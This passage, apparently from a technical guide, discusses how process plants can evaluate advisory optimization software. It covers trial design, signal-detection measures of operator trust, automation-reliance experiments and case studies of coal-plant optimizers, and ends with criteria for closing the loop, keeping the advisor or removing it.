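energy per tonne = a + b × feed quality + c × load + d × air temperature + e × advice

where "advice" is 1 when the display is on and 0 when it is off, so e is the effect of the advice. For example, energy per tonne might be 2% lower with the advice on. If those periods were also 3 °C warmer, and each degree normally saves 0.3%, then 0.9% of the saving came from the weather and about 1.1% from the advice.

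The regression should include only conditions that the advice can't change. Adding the tray temperature would remove the effect the trial is meant to measure, because changing that temperature is how the advice saves energy. Load belongs in the regression if the sales department sets it, but not if the advice is meant to increase production.

*Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex* (2008) shows how much can go wrong when a trial doesn't alternate between periods with the system on and off. James, McDermott and colleagues, who wrote it, worked for NeuCo, the supplier of the mostly closed-loop optimizers at this three-unit coal station in Illinois. They compared a year with the optimizers off, ending in April 2006, with a year with them on, ending in February 2008. To reduce the effect of load, they used only data from above 600 MW.

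| Average | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat rate, Unit 1 (Btu/kWh) | 9,931 | 9,882 | −0.5% |
| Heat rate, Unit 2 (Btu/kWh) | 10,171 | 10,090 | −0.8% |
| Heat rate, Unit 3 (Btu/kWh) | 10,021 | 10,053 | +0.3% |
| Ammonia for NOx removal, Unit 1 (lb/h) | 521 | 378 | −27% |
| Ammonia for NOx removal, Unit 2 (lb/h) | 512 | 468 | −9% |

Units 1 and 2 are superficially identical, but one saved three times as much ammonia as the other. James and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison like this can't show whether the optimizers or other disturbances caused a difference. Weather and the cleanliness of the condenser both affect the heat rate, and the coal's energy content fell during the project. So they also used models to separate these effects, and estimated an average heat-rate improvement of about 0.7%, less than half the 1.5% target.

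Their selection of data could also have favoured the optimizers. Operators could switch the software off, and the "on" year included only times when it was running. If they switched it off during upsets, the results excluded those bad hours. An advisory trial should count every hour of an "on" period, including hours when operators refused the advice, because they will also refuse some of it in normal use.

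The trial also has to be long enough. Suppose the plant in the first example spends $24 million a year on energy, so that the estimated benefit of $240,000 is a 1% saving. If daily energy use per tonne typically varies by 3% (one standard deviation), the number of days needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that saving is about

15.7 × (3 ÷ 1)² = 141

or 282 days in all. If correcting for feed, load and weather halves the variation to 1.5%, about 36 days in each condition are enough. Both figures treat the days as independent, which they rarely are, so engineers should estimate the length from the plant's own history before they start.

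Operators who learn from the advice during a trial, as those at Google and Borouge did, will also run the plant better when the display is off, so the measured benefit will be too small. Engineers can check for this by recording several weeks of normal operation before anyone sees the advice and comparing them with the "off" periods, after making the same corrections. This part of the result is less certain because it is a before-and-after comparison.

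## Testing whether trust is calibrated or habitual

After using an advisor for several months, some operators will be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, while others will habitually accept or ignore nearly all of them. A low follow rate at least prompts someone to ask why. A high rate is harder to interpret, because operators who judge the advice well can have the same follow rate as operators who have stopped checking it.

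### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. Operator A follows 72 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, while Operator B follows 72 and 18. B follows more recommendations overall (90% against 76%) but is as likely to follow a wrong one as a right one. A makes the correct decision in 88 cases, by following 72 right recommendations and rejecting 16 wrong ones. B makes the correct decision in 74 (72 + 2), fewer than the 80 B would get by accepting everything.

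Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures this difference. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that the operator follows it if the impression is above some threshold. The impressions from right advice form one bell curve and those from wrong advice another of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

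d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it. For example, z(0.9) is 1.28, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is −0.84. For A, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. For B, it is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0.

An operator who ignores nearly everything also has a d′ of 0, so the plant needs a second number for the threshold:

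c = −½ × [z(share of right advice followed) + z(share of wrong advice followed)]

A negative c means the operator is inclined to accept, and a positive one means the operator is inclined to refuse.

| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Follow rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who tells them apart | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| B, who accepts nearly everything | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0 | −1.3 |
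| C, who ignores nearly everything | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 0 | +1.3 |
| D, who accepts about three in four | 61 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 76% | 0.04 | −0.7 |

A and D have the same follow rate, although D can barely tell right advice from wrong.

Calibrated trust requires a sensible threshold as well as a high d′. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, someone with A's d′ would do best at a c of about −0.65, following 96% of the right advice and 34% of the wrong. If following wrong advice does four times as much harm as refusing right advice, the best c is 0, and the operator would follow 86% of the right advice and 14% of the wrong. An operator who looks too cautious may therefore have a better idea of how much harm a mistake does.

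These calculations need a fair count of the wrong recommendations, which is another reason to review a random sample of accepted advice. Engineers who reviewed only rejections would find 16 wrong recommendations in A's log and 2 in B's, and would conclude that both operators had rejected every wrong recommendation.

### A clean record on five errors

Even a fair count proves little if the advisor is seldom wrong. Suppose engineers find five wrong recommendations in an advisory period and operators rejected all five. If operators follow wrong advice with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)⁵. It falls to 5% when

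p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

So the 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate for wrong advice is still about 45%. Operators who accept one wrong recommendation in five would produce the same record of no wrong acceptances about a third of the time.

The upper bound on how often operators accept wrong recommendations falls below 10% only after they have received at least 29 wrong recommendations and rejected them all. If the advisor is wrong 2% of the time, the plant would need about 1,450 recommendations to collect 29 wrong ones. A period with no wrong recommendations provides no direct evidence about how operators would treat one.

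### The pasteurization experiments

Much of what psychologists know about trust in process automation comes from a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Muir and Moray (1996) had people run the plant with pumps they could control by hand or leave in automatic. The experimenters varied how well the pumps' controls and displays worked, and participants rated their trust after each session. People used the automation when they trusted it and took over by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored trusted automation less, which saves effort when the trust is deserved but makes faults easier to miss.

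*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for air traffic control, reports that larger faults reduced trust more. Distrust could also spread within one piece of equipment. When a pump's display was poor, people lost trust in that pump's control system even though it was working well, but not in similar, independent equipment.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four more experiments on a simulated pasteurization plant with three automatic controllers. Both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Lee then modelled how much people used each controller from their trust in it, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual leanings. The model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. Part of this came from the individual leanings, which matched people's general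 attitudes to automation, so experience with the plant doesn't explain all of the variation.

Operators' self-confidence probably affects whether they follow advice too, as the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues predicts, so they won't necessarily follow an improved advisor.

People were also slower to give up manual control than to give up automation. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Operators who stay in manual like this get little chance to find out that the automation would have done better.

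In a well-known finding, Muir and Moray reported that trust rested first on faith that the machine would cope with future situations, then on its overall dependability, and finally on the predictability of its actions. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with a reprogrammed plant, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students, and did not find this progression. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Trust still grew with use and recovered after faults if the machine then worked properly, but the faults had a fairly small effect on it.

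The main limit of these experiments for a plant with an advisor is that people chose who would control a pump rather than judging a series of recommendations. The results therefore can't show whether they would have followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones. People also notice a faulty pump quickly, but they may never notice a poor economic setpoint.

### The AutoCAMS experiments

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran an experiment closer to the use of an advisory system, in which people were given wrong advice. Its simulation, AutoCAMS, is a space capsule's life-support system that automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, an aid gives a diagnosis, and the participant must choose the right repair. To check the diagnosis, the participant clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which shows its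 reading for ten seconds. The software records every click, so the researchers know which readings each person checked before deciding.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, one had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, one had an aid that also listed actions to take, and one had an aid that carried out the actions once the participant agreed. Everyone with an aid knew that it was reliable but imperfect, and the researchers told them to check its diagnoses.

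The aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, and participants chose the correct repair almost every time. The aids then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 people using them followed it. The share who followed it ranged from 36% to 50% depending on the aid, a difference that chance could explain. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't too hard.

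During the 18 correct diagnoses, the follow rate would have been close to 100% both for the people who later caught the error and for those who didn't, so it would not have distinguished the two groups.

Recording whether people checked would not have helped much either. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the people who caught the error slowed down. They had kept up the routine of checking but had apparently stopped taking in what they saw, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

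Participants also checked less completely when checking took more work. They carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest diagnoses and 91.1% for the hardest, which they could confirm only by trying an action and watching the result. People whose aid would carry out the repair skipped more of those steps. An advisor that enters setpoints after one click could have a similar effect.

#### The effect of an earlier failure

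In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the most automated aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. It was then right 5 or 20 times before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many students followed the final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
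| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure seems to have made people much more careful. But the numbers are small, and two more errors in the right-hand column would have made the difference compatible with chance. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had already reported on the same 88 people, so the two papers count as one experiment.

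As in the Torino control-room experiments, trust ratings did not match behaviour. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking stayed high throughout, at 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for people who had experienced no failure. A trust questionnaire at the end would not have shown that the early failure still affected how much people checked.

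A longer run of correct advice made no clear difference. This is surprising because *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) attributes over-reliance partly to long periods in which automation works properly. However, the longer run in Berlin lasted only two hours, so the result doesn't rule out an effect that takes months to develop.

#### Training against one kind of failure

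People may learn to watch only for the kind of failure they have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained half of their participants with an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults. The other half were told only that failures were possible. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and then misdiagnosed another. The results cover 23 people.

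| Failure in the test | Trained with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault: participants who also missed it | 18% | 80% |
| Second missed fault: participants who also missed it | 18% | 22% |
| Wrong diagnosis: participants who followed it | About 74% | About 74% |

Participants who had only been warned learned quickly from experience, and did nearly as well as the others after meeting one missed fault. But this didn't carry over to diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of participants followed it, even though the aid had already missed two faults in the test. In a companion experiment, training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but they monitored the system no more closely when the aid was silent.

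In this experiment, unlike the first one by Manzey and colleagues, checking predicted who would catch the error. People who caught it had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier, correct diagnoses, while those who followed the wrong advice had looked at 49%. A plant could therefore treat a fall in checking as a warning sign. Steady checking is weaker evidence that operators will catch an error, because many people in the first experiment looked at the right readings and still followed the wrong advice.

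The share of people who followed a first wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to about 75% across the group's experiments, so none of these rates predicts the rate in a control room. The participants were students with a few hours of training. Experienced operators know their plant far better but may still follow wrong diagnoses. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review co-written by Manzey, finds that experts make these errors too, and that training and instructions don't prevent them. The experiment with an early failure suggests that the right training can make them less common.

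### Whether an advisory period teaches judgement or habit

An advisory period can build sound trust if operators notice the advisor's mistakes. While a person still makes each decision, operators can learn from a wrong recommendation before it does any damage, and an engineer can explain what caused it. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes studies in which people performed better once they knew the conditions in which an aid was likely to fail. In a naval command system, explanations of how the software reached its decisions and handled uncertainty helped operators predict when it would be right, and they neither trusted it blindly nor questioned everything.

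Operators get few chances to learn how an accurate advisor fails. Suppose an operator works 40 shifts during the advisory period and sees five recommendations on each, of which 2% are wrong. That makes 200 recommendations and about four mistakes. If only half of the mistakes become obvious, the operator can expect to notice two, and about 13% of operators will notice none (0.99²⁰⁰). Halving the error rate would raise that share to about 37%.

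Slow feedback makes it harder for operators to learn from bad recommendations. In AutoCAMS, a red warning light stayed on after a wrong repair, so the participant soon knew something had gone wrong. On the methanol column, a recommendation that wastes a little steam triggers no warning. The early failure in the Berlin experiment may have affected participants only because they could not miss it.

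An operator who skips a check and accepts good advice saves two minutes and suffers no consequences. Manzey and colleagues proposed that repeated experiences like this raise trust and reduce checking, which makes further shortcuts more likely. Their results support this only in part. Trust rose with correct advice, and in the first experiment participants gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, though they kept opening the essential ones. However, they had been told to check, and their sessions lasted hours, whereas an operator may go for months without finding an error.

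Habitual refusal can last even longer, because operators don't see what would have happened if they had followed the advice. Suppose an operator believes that half the recommendations to run closer to the purity limit are unsound, when in fact 90% are sound. If the operator refuses all of them, the column stays within its limits and nothing contradicts the belief. Trying ten of them under supervision would probably reveal the mistake, since about nine would go well. Engineers could also rerun some refused recommendations on a model and show the operator the results, although an operator who distrusts the advisor has little reason to believe a similar model.

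Operators are therefore unlikely to develop calibrated trust in economic setpoints through time alone. They are more likely to develop it for diagnoses such as a stuck valve, which someone can go and check. For setpoints, engineers have to provide the feedback by telling operators about every error they find, including cases where operators refused good advice or accepted bad advice without noticing.

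No published study appears to have tested how experienced process operators respond to setpoint advice that the researchers know is wrong, after the operators have used an advisor for months. A plant that wants to know whether its operators' trust is calibrated will have to run its own test.

### A simulator test with known wrong advice

Engineers should never test operators with false recommendations on a running plant, because doing so would create a hazard and give operators who found out good reason to distrust everything on the screen. They can run the same test safely in a training simulator. Operators should know beforehand that some advice in the session may be wrong, and that managers won't use the results to discipline anyone.

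Each planted error should be one that the advisor could really make and that the operator could detect from the information available. For the methanol column, engineers might use these:

| What is wrong | Advice shown | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser reads 0.02% methanol in the water, but the true figure is 0.09% | Lower the tray temperature from 92 °C to 90 °C | A recent laboratory sample, close to the 0.1% limit |
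| The optimizer doesn't know that the feed is about to change | Move to the best temperature for the old feed | The tank schedule |
| The steam price is out of date and too low | Raise the temperature to 94 °C | The current price on the energy display |

The test should cover every kind of advice the system gives, because the Berlin results suggest that caution about one kind of failure may not extend to another. It also has to include plenty of correct advice, because otherwise an operator who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

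The simulator must not share the planted error. If it uses the optimizer's own model and the same false data, the wrong move will appear to work, and operators will learn to accept it.

Some operators should face the same situations with no advice. If they also choose the wrong temperature, the scenario is too difficult and its results are weak evidence about trust. In the first Berlin experiment, the group without an aid served this purpose.

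After an operator responds to a wrong recommendation, the instructor can pause the simulation and ask which readings the operator looked at and what they showed. Manzey and colleagues did this with the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis in their second experiment. Six hadn't checked everything, four had looked at the right readings but couldn't report them correctly, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. These errors call for different remedies. Displaying the decisive reading beside the advice may help operators who skip checks, but it may help less with those who look at a reading without taking it in. Asking them to enter the reading before accepting the advice might work better.

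The session should end with an explanation of every planted error, because a test that leaves operators believing bad advice was good would do more harm than no test.

#### How much the test can show

The main difficulty is that the test changes how operators behave. After one obvious failure, they are likely to check more carefully, so only their response to the first wrong recommendation shows how the advisory period affected their trust. Later responses mostly show what the test has taught them, which is useful as training but makes an individual d′ score misleading. An operator who follows the first wrong recommendation and then rejects the next nine scores well on average, although the first response is the one that resembles normal work.

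A plant can pool operators' responses to their first wrong recommendation, but it will still have few data points. If 6 out of 30 operators follow that recommendation, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%. This estimate can reveal a serious problem but is too imprecise to certify a crew as safe.

Finding out whether the advisory period *caused* a habit is harder still. Engineers can't test the same people before and after, because the first test would affect the second. They could randomly choose half the operators to take the test before the period and the rest to take it afterwards. But they would need about 80 operators in each half, which few process units have, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share who follow wrong advice.

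People also behave differently in a simulator. They expect something to go wrong, they aren't eight hours into a night shift, and a mistake has no real consequences. If a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, operators will soon become more suspicious than they would be at work, where only 2% may be wrong. Long stretches of correct advice make the session more realistic but leave time for fewer wrong recommendations. Operators probably look more careful in a simulator than they are at work, so a bad result deserves more weight than a good one.

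## Deciding whether to close the loop, keep advising or withdraw

When an advisory period ends, the plant can let the software enter its recommended settings directly, leave operators to enter them, or take the advice off the screen. By then the plant should have five kinds of evidence, which may support different choices.

| Evidence | Close the loop | Keep advising | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
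| Reasons for rejection | Mostly lack of time, or advice that expired before anyone entered it | Often facts that no sensor measures | Mostly errors in a model that nobody can repair |
| Attributable follow rate | High, or low only because entry takes too long | Clearly above zero | Near zero, even with a better display |
| Measured benefit | Large when settings reach the plant promptly | Above the running costs, even with partial use | Negligible, even when operators apply the advice |
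| Operator workload | More changes than people can enter | A few changes a shift | Reading the advice costs more than it saves |
| Response to wrong advice | Automatic checks catch the errors | Operators catch most of the errors | Neither catches them |

How operators respond to wrong advice needs the most care, because closing the loop removes the person who might have stopped a bad move. If operators catch nine out of ten planted errors in a simulator, that is a good reason to keep their approval step, but it is no evidence that the software would be safe without them. Engineers should find out what the operators noticed, such as a laboratory result or a change in the tank schedule, and give the software the same information before it takes over. If operators catch almost none of the errors, keeping the loop open offers little protection.

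### Why a date or a target follow rate is not enough

A 90-day advisory period produces more evidence at some plants than at others. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a plant that displays ten a day will see about 18 wrong ones in that time, while a plant that displays one a day will see about two. If the 90 days fall in summer, neither plant will have tested the advice in winter. It is better to list what the period must cover, such as the main feeds, the load range, every crew and a minimum number of reviewed errors. The plant still needs a review date, or the advisory stage may continue simply because nobody makes a decision.

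Suppliers' schedules are a poor guide for deciding when to close the loop. Suppliers told EPRI that an optimizer could be in closed loop three to four months after a project began. EPRI advised utilities to plan for at least five to six months, and even that leaves operators little time to work with the optimizer's advice before the loop is closed.

A target follow rate can favor a plant where the advice has less effect. Suppose the target is 70%. Operators at one plant follow 75% of the displayed advice but would have made 70% of the recommended moves without it. Operators at another follow 45% but would have made only 10% without it. The second plant misses the target, even though its display changes 35 decisions in every 100, compared with five at the first.

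### Whether accepting advice predicts accepting automatic control

No published study appears to have measured both how often operators followed advice and how often the same operators then left the loop closed. The two rates may well be only weakly related, because an operator in advisory mode can skip one bad recommendation without affecting the rest, but in closed loop may have to switch the software off to stop a single bad move.

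Closed-loop systems also tend to make more moves. Suppose operators object to 2% of recommendations. If they get six recommendations in a 12-hour shift, they will object to one about every eight shifts. If the software moves the plant every five minutes, they will object to about three moves a shift at the same rate. Some of these would be repeats of one mistake, but operators would still have more to complain about. EPRI reports that operators disliked the frequent changes that optimizers required, especially during calibration.

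Conversely, operators who follow little advice because it is tedious to enter may welcome automatic control, as they did at Google. The most direct test is to close the loop on a few settings for several weeks and record when and why operators switch off automatic control.

### Selective use at Baldwin

The Baldwin project, which ran from 2004 to 2007, gave operators a master switch for the combustion optimizer and a separate switch for each fuel or air setting. The team made more than 50 settings available on Units 1 and 2 and at least 25 on Unit 3. According to Power Magazine's *CCPI bears first fruit*, operators are normally too busy to focus on some of these settings.

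James and colleagues report that the master switch was on for a growing share of the time on all three units. On Units 1 and 2, operators also tended to enable more of the individual settings. Many settings remained unused, and James and colleagues see this as an opportunity for further gains. The Baldwin plant had asked to start with the problems it most wanted to solve, to limit the risk to three heavily used units, so operators had not necessarily rejected the settings they left unused.

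The software also changed as use of the optimizer rose, so the rise doesn't prove that operators simply got used to it. Most of the early trouble on Units 1 and 2 came in 2005, while the team was learning how the units' cyclone burners behaved. These burners were designed for a different coal, and slag could build up in them. In December 2005 the team began to concentrate on keeping the burners stable and added expert rules. Operators may have left the optimizer on more because it had become better at keeping the burners stable, which they cared about.

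A plant with individual switches needs a stricter measure than the time the master switch is on:

effective use = total hours for which each setting was enabled ÷ (number of settings × hours available)

If the master switch is on 90% of the time but operators enable only 20 of 50 settings, effective use is 0.9 × 20 ÷ 50 = 36%.

In the supplier's before-and-after comparison, NOx fell by 12% to 14%, well above the 5% target. Heat rate improved by about 0.7%, short of the 1.5% target. James and colleagues say this was mainly because the optimizer prioritized burner stability and NOx.

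Measured stack NOx at high load fell less, by 1.3% on Unit 1, 6.0% on Unit 2 and 4.7% on Unit 3. On Units 1 and 2, catalytic equipment holds stack NOx near a setpoint, so producing less NOx in the furnace mostly reduces ammonia use. Unit 3 has no such equipment, so its 4.7% reduction is hard to reconcile with the headline figure.

Baldwin's managing director, Sam Krueger, told Power Magazine that the optimizer had helped staff understand how fuel and air affect NOx and slagging. People can evidently learn from a closed-loop system too, so training operators isn't enough reason to keep the loop open.

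### The 490 MW coal unit

*Sustainable NOx emission reduction at a coal-fired power station* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2019) describes two years of closed-loop operation at a 490 MW unit and reports 22.5% less NOx, 87% fewer high-temperature events and a final service factor of 86%. *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System for Coal-Fired Electricity Generation NOx Reduction* (Tuttle, Vesel and colleagues, 2020) attributes the service factor to high operator acceptance. Two of the five authors worked for Griffin Open Systems, which makes the software.

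The unit was Huntington Unit 2 in Utah, and the 22.5% and 86% figures match its best quarter, the last of 2018. Over full years, NOx was 15.2% below the earlier baseline in 2018 and 12.3% below it in 2019. The service factor fell to 77%, 69% and 61% in the next three quarters. The boiler's equipment was wearing out before an overhaul, and many operators turned the optimizer off to deal with the resulting problems. From the optimizer's activation to the end of 2019, the service factor was 60%. A plant that judged acceptance at the end of 2018 would have expected much steadier use than actually followed.

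The service factor also counted every hour in which any part of the optimizer was on. In the best quarter, the whole optimizer was on 66% of the time. In the first quarter of 2018, some part of it was on 66% of the time, but all of it was on only 2% of the time. Partial use seems to have greatly reduced the benefit. In 2018, NOx was generally no lower with parts of the optimizer off than with all of it off, except when operators had disabled only the oxygen control. Operators often disabled parts during trouble, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result is what one would expect when settings have to be adjusted together.

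One of those parts tilted the upper air nozzles. In the second quarter of 2018, operators had it switched off about a third of the time. The team then reprogrammed the tilts to deal with overheated boiler tubes, a recurring problem for operators. By the end of the year, operators almost never switched off only the tilts, and the service factor had risen from 54% to 86%. A researcher had also started working at the plant almost every day, which may have helped as much as the reprogramming. Asking operators why they disable a setting is likely to achieve more than urging them to leave it on.

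Taber International's *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping* reports that similar methods have since been installed at five other units, with six more installations scheduled. Plant owners evidently think the software is worth having, but these figures don't show how much of it their operators leave on.

### A high follow rate with poor rejection of wrong advice

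Suppose operators on the methanol column follow 88% of the displayed advice and would make 35% of the recommended moves without it. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) The trial shows a clear saving, but in a simulator, 14 of 20 operators (70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%) follow the first wrong recommendation.

A manager might conclude that closing the loop would change little, since operators accept nearly every recommendation. The system makes 3,650 recommendations a year. About 2% of them, or 73, are wrong, and each of these costs $1,000 on average if carried out. The correct recommendations are worth $250,000 a year if operators enter them and $280,000 if the software does. Engineers could add automatic checks that block 80% of the wrong recommendations.

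| Arrangement | Wrong moves a year | Loss from wrong moves | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice without checks | 51 | $51,000 | $199,000 |
| Closed loop without checks | 73 | $73,000 | $207,000 |
| Advice with checks | 10 | $10,000 | $240,000 |
| Closed loop with checks | 15 | $15,000 | $265,000 |

Closing the loop without checks gains $8,000 on average, too little to justify the risk of a rare but expensive failure. For example, a faulty analyser could make the software push the column in the wrong direction all night. The checks are worth $41,000 in advisory mode and $58,000 in closed loop, excluding the cost of building them, so the plant should add them before closing the loop.

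This plant should keep the system in advisory mode for now. One useful check would compare the analyser with the latest laboratory sample and block any move if the two disagree. Engineers should test the checks on the planted errors and on some good advice, because blocking too much good advice would cancel the benefit. If the checks work, the plant can close the loop on reflux flow first and on moves towards the purity limit last.

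### A low follow rate because entry takes too long

At a second plant, operators follow only 30% of the displayed advice and would make 10% of the recommended moves without it. In the simulator, 3 of 20 operators follow the first wrong recommendation. The plant's operators follow 60% of the advice on quiet shifts but 10% on busy ones, and most of the reasons they give for refusing it are about time.

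The system makes 12 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, each with four settings to change. An operator needs two minutes to check a recommendation and six to enter its settings, so following all 12 would take 96 minutes. If the software entered the settings once the operator approved them, the total would fall to 24 minutes.

The plant should make that change first, because it also tests the explanation. If the follow rate rises to 75%, entry was the obstacle. If it stays near 30%, operators have other objections, and closing the loop would impose advice they don't want. With 8,760 recommendations a year and a saving of $40 for each one followed, a rise from 30% to 75% would be worth about $158,000 a year (8,760 × 0.45 × $40). The gain would be smaller if operators were already following the most valuable recommendations.

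Engineers should then repeat the test with wrong advice, since operators may check recommendations less when they can approve them with a single click. If operators still reject most of the wrong advice and can spare the 24 minutes, the plant can keep one-click approval. It should close the loop only on settings that need to change more often than operators can approve the changes, and only after the software has the information operators used to spot mistakes.

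### Permanent advice, and removing an unused advisor

It makes sense to keep a system advisory permanently when a person has to act on its advice. Two of the five products at Baldwin remained almost entirely advisory. They alerted staff to lost efficiency and equipment problems, including a damaged air duct, which changing a setpoint could not repair. James and colleagues acknowledge that the value of such systems is much harder to estimate than that of closed-loop control. A system can also stay advisory permanently where the best settings change only a few times a week, or where security rules prevent the software from writing to the control system. In either case, operators have to be able to catch the software's mistakes.

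The benefit also has to cover the running costs. EPRI put a supplier's support contract at $20,000 to $40,000 a year in 2005. Adding $15,000 to $30,000 for part of an engineer's time gives a total of $35,000 to $70,000 a year. An advisor that saves $25,000 a year isn't worth keeping at that price, even if operators like it.

Disuse alone doesn't prove the advice is bad. Some utilities in EPRI's survey, for example, switched off optimizers they could have recalibrated to save ammonia. Before removing an unused advisor, engineers should apply its recommendations under supervision for a few weeks. If this produces no benefit, the plant should remove the advisor. If it does, the plant can make one attempt to fix whatever keeps operators from using the advice, with a deadline and a named engineer in charge. It should remove the advisor if the attributable follow rate is still near zero at the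 deadline, or if no one will maintain the model. Engineers should immediately take any advice they know is unsafe off the screen.

Leaving an ignored advisor running incurs licence fees and gets operators used to ignoring a part of the screen where a better system may later appear. Before the plant removes it, engineers should save the log, adopt any better settings it found as the new baseline, and keep the model if anyone uses it for off-line studies. They should also tell operators why the plant is removing it, because people who spent months reporting its errors will otherwise have little reason to do the same for the next one.
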